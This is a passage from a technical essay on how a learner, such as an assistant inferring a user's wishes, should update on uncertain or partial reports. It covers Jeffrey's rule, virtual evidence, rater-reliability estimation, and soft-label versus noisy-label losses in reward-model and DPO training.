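An assistant could adapt this by asking whether the colleague's "yes" passed on real knowledge or was a guess. With weights of 0.67 and 0.33, it gets 0.67 × 0.73 + 0.33 × 0.40, which is 0.62 again. If it later puts all the weight on a guess, it returns to 0.40. Yablo concedes that no algorithm will set the weights. For the assistant, however, Bayes' rule sets them using its model of the colleague, so Yablo's rule adds little. Yablo's rule is more useful for experiences whose probability the learner couldn't have estimated beforehand.

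Yablo also considers the objection that the learner should condition on everything about how the information arrived. He calls descriptions of how it arrived "bafflingly complex" and doubts that anyone could know their implications in advance. This worry is fair for a glimpse of a coin, and it applies to some extent even to a message, because the assistant needs a rough model of how colleagues answer.

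Even a good model can leave something out. The jelly bean's observer could have conditioned on "the bean looks red", which gives the right answer about the lighting. Gallow replies that she might later learn that someone had slipped her a drug that makes her a poor judge of how things look to her. If she moves back another step, later evidence could always undercut that step too. The assistant faces the same problem if it learns that someone forged the colleague's email, or that the colleague had confused the user with someone of the same name, and its designers had allowed for neither possibility.

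If the assistant has kept the message and its original probabilities, it can add the missing possibility and recalculate. Surprises can still be a problem, because it must judge in hindsight how likely such a confusion was.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

The 70% and 80% in this example have to be estimated, and there are seldom enough confirmed answers to show how often a colleague is right. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating raters' error rates without confirmed answers. It relies on the fact that accurate raters who work independently tend to agree with each other.

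Suppose three colleagues answer the same long list of yes-or-no questions. Each has a fixed accuracy p, the same for questions whose true answer is "yes" and those whose true answer is "no", and their mistakes are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which leads to

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Suppose Ann and Bob agree on 74% of the questions, Ann and Carol on 66%, and Bob and Carol on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve Ann and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.64 for her, so 2p − 1 is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for Bob and 70% for Carol, and none of it requires knowing the correct answers.

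The assistant can then weight their answers. Ann's "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 9:1, Bob's 4:1 and Carol's 7:3. If Ann says "yes" and the other two say "no", her answer almost exactly cancels theirs, whereas a majority vote would go against her.

The full Dawid–Skene model gives each rater a separate error rate for each true answer, so someone who says "yes" to everything doesn't look reliable just because most of the true answers are "yes". The usual algorithm starts with the majority answer to each question, estimates the raters' error rates from those answers, uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats until the estimates stabilize. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes RE-PO, a method derived from this model that uses a similar procedure to reweight human preferences when training language models.

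With only two raters, the method can't separate their accuracies. Agreement of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but it fits 98% and 75% equally well.

Copying does more damage, because it makes raters look accurate. Suppose Bob copies all his answers from Carol, who is right 70% of the time. They agree on everything, and each agrees with Ann on 66% of the questions. The calculation then estimates that Bob and Carol are right 100% of the time and that Ann, still the best of the three, is right 66% of the time. More questions won't correct this, because the calculation wrongly assumes that the raters answer independently.

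The calculation also leaves the sign of 2p − 1 undetermined, because it takes a square root. Ann's value could be −0.8 instead of 0.8, which would make her accuracy 10% instead of 90%. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% produce exactly the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 70%, because three people who are usually wrong also tend to agree. The usual solution is to assume that most raters are right more often than not. A few known answers can test this assumption. If all three colleagues correctly answer a question that the user has settled herself, the odds in favour of the higher accuracies rise by a factor of 84.

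The model also assumes that each question has one true answer, so a user who accurately reports unusual tastes looks unreliable.

### Raters to trust, ignore or invert

A rater who is reliably wrong is more useful than one who guesses, because the assistant can reverse that rater's answers, as it could with the colleague whose "80%" lowered the probability of E to 0.14. Dropping the answers of a rater who is wrong 80% of the time loses as much information as dropping those of one who is right 80% of the time.

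Hosseini and colleagues apply this idea to preference-based reinforcement learning, in which people compare two stretches of a machine's behaviour and a reward model learns to score behaviour from their choices. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns a trust value α for each rater at the same time as the reward model R:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α × [R(A) − R(B)])

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1.39 points higher than B, a rater with a trust value of 1 prefers A 80% of the time, a rater with a value of 0 half the time, and a rater with a value of −1 only 20% of the time. The learner can still use the last rater's choices by reversing them. If everyone has a trust value of 1, this is the standard Bradley–Terry model of comparisons.

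During training, a rater's value tends to rise if their choices agree with the current reward model and fall if they contradict it. If the choices are unrelated to the reward model, it tends towards zero. Raters don't have to judge the same pairs, because the shared reward model connects their answers. This is an advantage over comparing agreement rates when each comparison has only one label.

But the problem of the two square roots arises here too. Reversing the sign of every trust value and every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged, but a machine trained on the reversed rewards would pursue what people dislike. TriTrust-PBRL starts with all rewards at zero and every rater weighted equally, so the larger group determines the direction of learning. Hosseini and colleagues therefore assume that reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones. In synthetic tests where this was true, the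 method found the correct direction about 99% of the time.

They also tested it on four simulated control tasks, with some of the experts noisy or adversarial. It learned to perform well where PEBBLE, the method it builds on, collapsed because it weighted all feedback equally. When the experts were adversarial, it also beat methods that look for bad labels one comparison at a time. Reversal should help most with adversarial experts, because every reversed answer is informative.

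Reversing someone's answers is harder to justify when they simply have different tastes. Suppose most users want the assistant to ask before deleting files, and a minority consistently choose the opposite. With one reward model for everyone, the minority's trust values would become negative, and the method would count each "don't ask me" as evidence that people want to be asked. Ignoring these users would at least avoid counting their answers as support for the opposite preference. Hosseini and colleagues mention another method, Crowd-PrefRL, which can identify minority viewpoints, but in its tests every user answered every question.

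Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate trust, which they call "rationality", from information about the rater instead of giving each person a separate value. A value of zero or below means that the rater may be inexpert or adversarial. To separate rationality from reward, they fix part of the rationality formula in advance. Otherwise, the same data could come from very rational raters who see small differences in quality or from less rational raters who see large ones. This assumption serves part of the purpose that the reliable majority serves in TriTrust-PBRL.

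Their method also calculates a margin of error for each reward. A system that generates several answers can then choose the one with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate, so it doesn't pick an answer merely because an uncertain estimate happened to be high. In their experiments, systems that did this chose better answers in various settings.

The information about raters can include age, gender and other demographic details, so the word "rationality" is risky. If older users want more confirmations than younger ones, a model with a single reward may fit the difference by assigning one age group a lower rationality. We can't tell from choices alone whether a group is worse at recognising a good answer or wants something else. Questions with known answers can help here too, provided they are questions of fact. If a rater spots factual errors as well as everyone else but marks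 down confirmations, the cause is probably a different preference rather than worse judgement.

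## Training reward models on uncertain preferences

Developers usually train a reward model on thousands of comparisons instead of updating a learner's beliefs one message at a time. Suppose raters who know the assistant's user judge whether she would prefer that it ask before deleting her old files (A) or delete them without asking (B). Most raters pick one option, but one writes, "I'm about 80% sure she'd prefer A." The developer has to put that 80% into a training formula. Some formulas treat it much as Jeffrey's rule does, and others treat it as virtual evidence.

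### Learning scores from plain choices

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, to which TriTrust-PBRL added its trust values. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the formula gives each option a hidden strength, and an option's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths. If we write each strength as e raised to a reward r, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / [e^r(A) + e^r(B)] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

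The chance that a rater picks A depends only on the gap between the rewards. As before, a gap of ln 4 (about 1.39) makes that chance 80%.

Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If p is the model's predicted probability of A, a single choice of A contributes a loss of −ln p. This loss keeps shrinking as p approaches 1, so training on this example alone would keep widening the gap between the rewards for A and B. If 80 raters choose A and 20 choose B, the total loss is −80 ln p − 20 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.8. A reward model can therefore learn about disagreement from plain choices if several people judge the same pair. But many datasets contain only one comparison per prompt, and according to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), developers typically reduce multiple votes to a single majority label.

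A reward model's prediction of 0.8 may reflect divided opinion among many raters or a lack of similar comparisons in its training data. *RewardUQ* (2026) evaluates models that represent the second kind of uncertainty separately, as a range around each reward. If the rewards are 1.39 for A and 0 for B, and each could be off by 0.5, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 0.80 but could be from 0.60 to 0.92. More data should narrow that range, even if raters remain divided.

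### Two losses for "80% sure"

The usual way to enter the rater's 80% is as a soft label, a training target of 0.8 instead of 1. The loss, called cross-entropy, is then

−0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

For a preference labeled 0.8, the cross-entropy loss has zero slope when 0.8/p = 0.2/(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted probability. This gives p = 0.8 and a reward gap of ln 4. If the model already predicts 0.95, training on this example lowers its prediction.

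Alternatively, the developer can assume that the rater chose A but had a 20% chance of choosing wrongly. The probability that she would say "A" is then 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), and the loss is

−ln[0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)]

The expression in brackets rises steadily from 0.2 at p = 0 to 0.8 at p = 1, so the best prediction is p = 1. This noisy-label loss uses 0.8 as the reliability of the answer, not as a target for p.

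The slopes of the two losses have a simple connection with Jeffrey's and Pearl's rules. Each slope determines how strongly one example pushes the reward gap upwards:

soft label: 0.8 − p

noisy label: 0.8p / [0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)] − p

The fraction in the second line is the posterior from Pearl's method, with p as the prior and a likelihood ratio of 4:1. In the first line, 0.8 is the posterior from Jeffrey's rule. In both cases the push is the difference between the rule's answer and the model's current prediction:

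| Current prediction p | Plain choice of A | Soft label of 0.8 | Noisy label, 80% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +0.70 | +0.50 | +0.33 |
| 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| 0.80 | +0.20 | 0 | +0.14 |
| 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.15 | +0.04 |

The pushes are equal at 0.5, where the two rules also agree.

The difference becomes large when several raters hedge. Suppose eight raters say they are 80% sure of A and two say they are 80% sure of B. The soft labels average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the soft-label loss is smallest at p = 0.68, while the noisy-label loss is smallest at p = 1. If one option is better and each rater has an independent 20% chance of error, an 8–2 split is the expected result when A is better. Soft labels then count the raters' doubt twice, once in the split and again in each hedge. Training on the raters' choices alone, without the percentages, would give 0.8.

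### What the percentage refers to

The right loss depends on what the rater means and on what the developer wants p to represent:

| What the rater means | What p should represent | Suitable loss |
|---|---|---|
| "80% of people prefer A." | The share of people who prefer A | Soft label |
| "I would choose A 80% of the time." | How often this rater chooses A | Soft label |
| "I think A is better, but there's a 20% chance I've misjudged." | The probability that A is the better option | Noisy label |

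The rater who is 80% sure about the user's wishes belongs in the last row if the user has a settled preference. Her doubt is about her own judgement, and it would be odd to train the model to predict that the user wants to be asked only 80% of the time. If the developer instead wants to know what users in general prefer, a survey figure of 80% is a sensible target. (The same difference between one patient and many separated Pearl's answer from Jeffrey's in the disease example.)

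In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) interpret a hedged preference as the share of the population that would prefer a response. They propose telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response, and they then train on 0.75 as a soft label. Their method assumes that raters' answers average out to the true share. For example, if 80% of people prefer A and raters can answer only "better", "same" or "worse", then 60% might say "better" and 40% "same", which averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

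Averaging raters' stated confidence to estimate the share of people who prefer A is reasonable if raters know roughly what other people like. It fails if they are reporting the chance that their own judgment is mistaken. If everyone would prefer A after enough thought, the true share is 1, but the average of many "80% sure" answers is still 0.8. Clear instructions help because they settle what the number means before training.

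### Distributional evidence and cross-entropy

Distributional evidence, the method for reports of how often something happens, explains what a soft label counts for. Tolpin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Conditioning*, define the likelihood of a whole pattern of frequencies q, given a hypothesis x, as

P(pattern q | x) ∝ exp[Σ q(y) ln P(y | x)]

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. With only two outcomes and a frequency of 80% for A, this becomes

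p^0.8 × (1 − p)^0.2

Taking the negative logarithm gives the cross-entropy loss for a soft label of 0.8. Training on soft labels therefore chooses the model that makes the reported frequencies most likely in this sense. Tolpin and colleagues also prove that the best hypothesis is the one whose predictions have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the pattern.

If A wins eight of ten comparisons, their joint likelihood is p⁸(1 − p)². A soft label of 0.8 has the tenth root of that likelihood, p^0.8 (1 − p)^0.2, so it counts as a single comparison with an averaged result. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts with every value of p equally probable, and so expects A to win half the time. One soft label of 0.8 raises that expectation to 0.60, and ten raise it to 0.75. If the rater had counted a hundred of her own decisions before saying "80%", a single soft label would greatly understate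 her evidence.

Tolpin and colleagues also considered a rival definition, Σ q(y) P(y | x), which here is the noisy-label likelihood, 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p). This is a weighted arithmetic average of p and 1 − p, whereas the soft-label likelihood is the geometric average with the same weights. They rejected the arithmetic version partly because it can favour a hypothesis that always predicts the most common outcome over one that matches the frequencies. That is a good reason to reject it when q represents frequencies, but it is the behaviour we want when q represents the chance that a rater misjudged, since a rater's doubt is no reason to think that the better option is better only 80% of the time.

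### The same 80% under three rules

Suppose a learner assigns probability 0.5 to each of two hypotheses. Under the first, a rater picks A with probability 0.9, and under the second, with probability 0.3. The learner then receives an uncertain report that gives A a probability of 0.8.

Jeffrey's rule averages the probabilities that would follow from each definite choice, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2. The 0.9 hypothesis would have a probability of 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 after a choice of A and 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 after a choice of B, so its posterior is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.625. Under virtual evidence, the likelihoods of the two hypotheses are 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, so the posterior is 0.74/1.12 = 0.661. Under distributional evidence, the likelihoods are 0.580 and 0.355, and the posterior is 0.620.

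These answers are close together, but only because 0.9 is the better hypothesis on any reading. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a learner choosing between 0.8 and 0.99:

| Method | Probability of 0.9 (against 0.3) | Probability of 0.8 (against 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule | 0.625 | 0.548 |
| Virtual evidence | 0.661 | 0.461 |
| Distributional evidence, unnormalised | 0.620 | 0.606 |
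| Distributional evidence, normalised | 0.679 | 0.431 |

Virtual evidence now favours 0.99, while Jeffrey's rule and unnormalised distributional evidence favour 0.8.

The last row differs because of a constant that most people leave out. The likelihoods of all the percentages a rater might report should add up to 1 for each hypothesis, and p^0.8 (1 − p)^0.2 comes from a formula that doesn't meet this requirement. If every percentage from 0 to 100 is possible, the learner has to divide by

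Z(p) = (2p − 1) / ln[p/(1 − p)]

which is 0.36 for the 0.9 hypothesis and 0.47 for the 0.3 hypothesis. Munk and colleagues point out that Tolpin and colleagues never calculate this constant, and that leaving it out is equivalent to changing the prior. In the first example, the learner behaves as if it had started by giving the 0.9 hypothesis a probability of 0.44 instead of 0.50.

Gordon-Rodriguez, Pleiss and colleagues (2020) make the same objection to soft labels in *Uses and Abuses of the Cross-Entropy Loss*. Cross-entropy is a likelihood when the labels are plain choices, but not when they are fractions. They recommend restoring the missing normalizing constant. In a reward model, this moves the best value of p for a soft label of 0.8 to about 0.99, because the corrected formula treats the reported percentage as the random quantity and matches its average, rather than p, to 0.8. We can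 therefore no longer read p as the chance that a rater chooses A.

The correction has helped little in practice. In an image-recognition test by Gordon-Rodriguez and colleagues, it raised accuracy from 87.0% to 87.6% when they removed the usual safeguards against overfitting, but it didn't help networks that used batch normalisation, a common training technique. When they trained a program to imitate an expert player of the video game Pong, the correction cut the average score from 20.9 to 8.8. *Robust Classification by Coupling Data Mollification with Label Smoothing* (2024) also reports no improvement from adding it. Developers who want p to match a frequency have good reason to keep ordinary cross-entropy, even though cross-entropy isn't strictly a probability of the label.

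### From label smoothing to robust preference training

Soft labels became common through label smoothing, which developers use to stop a model from becoming overconfident. They replace each definite label with a mixture of that label and an even split among all the options. With two options and 10% smoothing, a label of 1 becomes 0.95. They smooth every label in the same way, whether the rater was certain or guessing.

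The technique reached preference learning through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023 that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward of a response is implicit in how much more probable the trained model makes it than a fixed reference model does:

r(response) = β × ln(new probability / reference probability)

plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. The constant β controls how far the model may move from the reference. A soft label of 0.8 still aims for a reward gap of ln 4, but that doesn't mean the model ends up choosing A 80% of the time. With β = 0.1, a gap of ln 4 multiplies the odds on A over B by 4¹⁰, or about a million. The target limits the reward gap, and β determines how strongly the model acts on it.

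Two variants of DPO deal with wrong labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes conservative DPO (cDPO) as converting an assumed error rate into soft labels, and robust DPO (rDPO) as using a corrected loss to offset the errors. If 20% of labels are wrong, cDPO trains towards 0.8. Its purpose is to handle misjudgements, but its formula treats the error rate as a target. The rDPO loss for a label of A is

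[0.8 × (loss for choosing A) − 0.2 × (loss for choosing B)] / 0.6

If A is right, 80% of the labels are A and 20% are B. Averaged over those labels, the terms for choosing B cancel, leaving only the ordinary loss for choosing A. A single example still pushes the gap upwards when p is close to 1, much more strongly than a noisy label does.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) explicitly states this approach's assumption that the true probability of people preferring the better response is 1. Any disagreement must then be error, which is plausible for questions of fact but not for questions of taste.

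### Experiments with graded and stated confidence

Developers can't work out which loss to use for hedged answers by asking the same question again, because uncertain preferences and mistakes can produce the same rate of agreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons of AI responses after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, we'd expect this figure if every participant chose one of the two responses 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. We'd also expect it if they had fixed preferences but made a mistake 20% of the time. "Slightly better" answers were particularly inconsistent, and the researchers tested their models only on comparisons where the participant had said "much better".

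Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, asked for confidence directly. Thirteen people each made 40 comparisons between vibrations of a game controller, and rated their confidence in each choice from 1 ("very unsure") to 5 ("very sure"). The system converted each rating into a noise level:

| Confidence | Noise level | Chance of choosing the better option when it is better by 1 unit |
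|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 54% |
| 2 | 3.35 | 62% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 72% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.01 | Almost 100% |

The last column follows from the study's formula if we ignore a small extra noise term. An unsure choice pushes the estimated gap up weakly but never pulls it down, so this is a form of virtual evidence. The researchers set the five noise levels with pilot studies and simulations. In their main simulation, the artificial user always chose the better option and reported low confidence when the two were close. For such a user, "very unsure" is good evidence that the gap is small, but the formula doesn't use it. Zhang and colleagues report that the system settled on a stable model of each person's taste within 40 comparisons and that participants were satisfied with its recommendations. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the confidence ratings contributed.

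Graded answers such as "slightly better" are more common than percentages, and developers have several improvised ways to use them. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, list examples that include these:

| Rating | Soft label | Reward gap the soft label aims for | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 | 3 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 | 2 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 | 1 |
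| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0 |

A margin is a number subtracted from the reward gap before the loss is calculated, so a stronger preference, which gets a larger margin, needs a larger gap to reach the same loss. Soft labels imply target gaps similar in size to these margins, but a soft label of 0.75 pulls the gap down if it exceeds 1.10, while a margin of 1 keeps pushing it up however large it is.

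Afsharrad and colleagues object that nobody has explained why raters would behave as these numbers imply. They instead propose a model in which a rater perceives the reward gap with some noise and says "slightly better" if the result falls between two thresholds, which the system learns from data along with the rewards. If those thresholds are 0.5 and 2, the answer is most probable when the true gap is 1.25, so training on it raises an estimated gap that is smaller than 1.25 and lowers one that is larger. In the terms used for the colleague's email, this is conditioning on the message, because the system computes how probable that answer would be for each possible gap. The approach matched or beat the improvised methods on several benchmarks, and it predicted the strength of held-out preferences to within one level about 85% of the time. Liu and colleagues also found that their reward models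 were more accurate with five answer levels than with three or two, and that adding some ties to the training data improved them further.

Strength and confidence aren't the same, however. A rater can be certain that A is only slightly better, or suspect that it is much better without being sure. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give each its own place in the formula:

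score = (reward gap − margin for the stated strength) / scale for the prompt

The training loss is −ln σ(score). A larger scale makes the loss less sensitive to how far the reward gap is from the margin. The method estimates the scale by training five pilot models, each without a fifth of the prompts, and comparing their reward gaps on the held-out prompts with the preference strengths raters stated. A small network then learns which kinds of prompt have larger errors. It has to generalise across prompts because one comparison can't show whether a prompt is confusing or its two responses are nearly equal.

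With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a version of the method that also corrects for response length beat ordinary DPO in 68% of comparisons on 400 prompts and 65% on 800, counting ties as half. An AI reward model judged the comparisons. On another benchmark, this version won 21.6% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo and DPO won 16.4%, after the scores were adjusted for length. The method's own length correction makes it hard to credit these gains to its treatment of uncertainty. Khorasani and colleagues also warn that the fitted scale may reflect errors in the pilot models as well as unclear prompts or raters' doubts.

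### Soft labels from several raters

Most experiments with soft labels use the split among several raters, not one rater's stated doubt. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared training on the full split with training on the majority label, using three datasets of ambiguous images and texts. Models trained on the full split were at least as accurate on all three. Their predictions were also closer to the raters' split, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence 32% lower on average, and their uncertainty correlated 61% more strongly with the raters' disagreement. The researchers argue that when raters legitimately disagree, the split is the right target, not a noisy estimate of one. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) also finds that the main benefit of human soft labels is better calibration.

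It may not matter whether the model is trained on the split as a fraction or on individual labels. Training on 0.8 has the same average effect as training on A in 80% of passes through the data and on B in the other 20%, because cross-entropy is linear in the label. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) tested this and found no significant difference when the full split was available. Both methods had a calibration error of 0.019, compared with 0.082 for majority labels. With only a few raters per example, training on individual labels worked better in all 12 conditions. One likely reason to be cautious about fractions is that a split among three people poorly estimates the split in the population.

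Developers may not need to retrain. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) predicts how five raters would judge the severity of online bullying. A model trained on majority labels had a Brier score of 0.294 (lower is better). A simple correction to its output probabilities, fitted to the raters' splits, reduced this to 0.144. Also training on the splits reduced it only slightly further, to 0.137. Label smoothing, which ignores the splits, reached 0.271.

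### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

None of these experiments trains the same model on the same stated confidences with both losses. The closest is a table in *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) that compares cDPO and rDPO with ordinary DPO on three small language models and seven benchmarks. Across the 21 results, the average win rate against ordinary DPO is 46.1% for cDPO and 48.7% for rDPO, where 50% means equal performance. rDPO beats cDPO in 14 of the 21.

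This is weak evidence for the noisy-label reading. Both methods did worse than ignoring the problem, and they assume one error rate for a whole dataset rather than using each rater's own confidence. It is also unclear which rDPO the table contains. Cho and colleagues cite one source for robust losses and another, Park and colleagues (2024), for the rDPO they tested. A well-known method by Park and colleagues with almost the same abbreviation corrects for response length, not wrong labels.

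Cho and colleagues' own method allows for both kinds of uncertainty. It divides each example's influence among three possibilities: the label is right, it is reversed, or the pair is a tie. It trains in the opposite direction for a reversed label and discourages a large gap between the two responses for a tie. The method averaged a 60.5% win rate over 57 results, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. However, it weighs the possibilities by checking whether the label agrees with the model's current preference. If the model is wrong, the method may treat correct labels as reversed and reinforce the error. They reduce this risk by starting with ordinary DPO and introducing the corrections gradually.

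A direct test would need comparisons with known answers and raters who give percentages. The assistant's developers could ask colleagues what various users want, then check their answers against settings the users had chosen themselves. If the colleagues who say "80%" are right about 80% of the time, the developers could train one reward model with each loss and see which predicts the remaining users' settings better.

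## Feedback that covers only part of the question

The reports so far have all addressed the assistant's whole question, even if the reporter was unsure of the answer, but people often address only part of it. A colleague may know what the user would want if a file belonged to a client, but not whether this file does. The user may see what the assistant did and say nothing. A rater may judge the assistant's work after looking at only some of it. The assistant then has to decide what to believe about the rest, and the obvious ways of doing so are often wrong.

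### "If it's a client's file"

Suppose the assistant wants to delete an old file and thinks there is a 50% chance that it belongs to a client. Whether or not it does, the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that the user would want to be asked first. A colleague writes, "If the file is a client's, I'm 75% sure she would want to be asked."

Jeffrey's rule needs new probabilities for a partition, but the colleague has supplied only a conditional probability. In *Learning From Conditionals*, Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019) reject treating a conditional such as "if it's a client's, she wants to be asked" as a single claim, false only when the file is a client's and she doesn't want to be asked, because this can produce the wrong update. Here that claim already has a probability of 0.75, so adopting the colleague's figure of 75% would change nothing. If the colleague had said "50%", adopting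 the figure would have changed a great deal, even though the assistant already believed it about clients' files.

The assistant could instead pick the distribution closest to its old one, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, in which the conditional probability is 0.75. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) explains that this method generalises Jeffrey's rule. But Bas van Fraassen's *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981) describes a strange result of using it.

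His example borrows from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin's patrol is lost in an area divided equally between her own Blue Army and the Red Army. Each half contains a headquarters area and a second company area, and she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four quarters. Before her radio fails, her base tells her that it doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the headquarters area.

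Her numbers are the same as the assistant's, with Red territory in place of clients' files:

| | Before | Minimum divergence | Intuitive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's file, wants to be asked | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| Client's file, doesn't | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.125 |
| Other file, wants to be asked | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Other file, doesn't | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| **Not a client's file** | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

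When van Fraassen put the problem to audiences, people overwhelmingly said that Judy's probability of being in Blue territory should stay at 0.50, but minimising the divergence raises it to 0.53. By the same calculation, a remark about what the user wants for clients' files makes the assistant more confident that this file isn't a client's.

This happens because changing the conditional probability from 0.50 to 0.75 adds 0.13 times the new probability that the file is a client's to the divergence. The assistant can therefore lower the total slightly, from 0.065 to 0.063, by making it less probable that the file is a client's. The shift grows with more extreme figures. A message of 7/8 raises the probability of Blue territory to 0.58, and that probability approaches 2/3 as the stated figure approaches 1.

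The probability that the file isn't a client's also never falls, whatever the message. "25%" raises it just as much as "75%" does, and only "50%" leaves it unchanged. Grove and Halpern (2013) ask in *Probability Update* whether Judy, if she knows that a radio message is coming, should then raise her probability before it arrives. This is a serious objection, because a shift that can only go up breaks Huttegger's condition that a learner's prior must be an average of its possible posteriors.

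Other measures of closeness give different answers. Formulas from Eva and colleagues put the probability that the file isn't a client's at 0.52 with the Hellinger distance and 0.56 with the chi-squared divergence. If the learner swaps the old and new distributions in the Kullback–Leibler formula, the probability stays at 0.50. Eva and colleagues favour this version because it gives the learner the beliefs that she would previously have expected to be most accurate on a logarithmic measure.

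The main defence of the strange answer, which Peter Williams pointed out to van Fraassen, is that minimum divergence smoothly approaches the result of ordinary conditioning as the message nears certainty. If Judy learns that she is definitely not in the Red second company area, ordinary conditioning leaves three equally probable quarters, two of them Blue, so the probability of Blue becomes 2/3. The version that Eva and colleagues prefer keeps this probability at 0.50 for a message of 99.9%, then jumps to 2/3 for one of 100%.

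### Conditioning on the conditional

Grove and Halpern reply that Judy should condition on the message, treating it as a true report of what her base believes rather than an instruction to change her own beliefs. They assume that, before the message, Judy spreads her probability evenly over all the ways her base might divide its confidence among the four areas. The base's confidence that she is in Blue territory is then independent of how it divides its confidence in Red between the two Red areas, so learning "3/4" gives her no information about Blue. If she sets her own probabilities to the average of what her base might believe, Blue stays at 1/2 for every possible message, including "certainly".

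The assistant can do a simpler version of this. Suppose the colleague would write her sentence with probability 0.3 if the user wants to be asked about clients' files and 0.1 if the user doesn't, whoever owns this file. If the file isn't a client's, and the user's wishes about such files are unrelated to those about clients' files, the probability of the sentence is the average, 0.2. The four rows of the table therefore get weights of 3, 1, 2 and 2, which produce the intuitive answer exactly. These are also the ratios to enter as virtual evidence. A designer who weighted the first two rows 3 and 1 but left the others at 1 would raise the probability of a client's file to 0.67, an error in the opposite direction.

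This also explains the case where the answer is certain. Suppose the assistant asks someone who knows all about this file, "Is it a client's file that she doesn't want to be asked about?" and hears "no". That rules out one row, so the probability that it isn't a client's file should rise to 2/3. But if the colleague says, "She always wants to be asked about clients' files", the colleague has described the user's habits, not who owns this file. The probability should then stay at 1/2, even though both answers rule out the same row.

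Grove and Halpern acknowledge how much their result assumes. There is more than one way to spread probability "evenly" over beliefs, and they also assume that the base could only have sent a message of this form. That last assumption could easily fail in an office. If the colleague is twice as likely to bring up clients when she suspects that the file is a client's, and she is usually right, her choice of subject is evidence about the owner. The assistant has to judge whether this is the case from what it knows about her.

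Some philosophers still defend a mechanical rule. *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2011) argues that Jeffrey's rule can solve the problem after all. The assistant could apply the rule to three possibilities with new probabilities of 3/8, 1/8 and 1/2, but it would first have to decide to keep the 1/2. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) argues that an intuitive approach to Judy's case in fact supports the minimum-divergence answer. Grove and Halpern's approach seems better for messages, because it requires the learner to consider why the speaker said what she did.

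### When the user says nothing

Now suppose the assistant deletes some files without asking, and the user doesn't react. She would object to an unwanted deletion 60% of the time and never to a wanted one. Silence therefore has probability 1 if the deletion was wanted and 0.4 if it wasn't, a likelihood ratio of 5:2 in favour of "wanted". If we count any deletion without asking as unwanted when E is true, the probability of E falls from 0.40 to 0.21. The probability of F, that she wants to be asked before emails go out, falls from 0.50 to 0.42.

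Jeffrey's rule has nothing to adopt here, since silence contains no figure. The other two methods can both use it, but they need to know how often this user stays silent in each case. They also need to know whether she noticed:

| Chance that she noticed | Chance of silence if unwanted | Ratio in favour of "wanted" | P(E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 2.5:1 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 1.4:1 | 0.32 |
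| 10% | 0.94 | 1.06:1 | 0.39 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1:1 | 0.40 |

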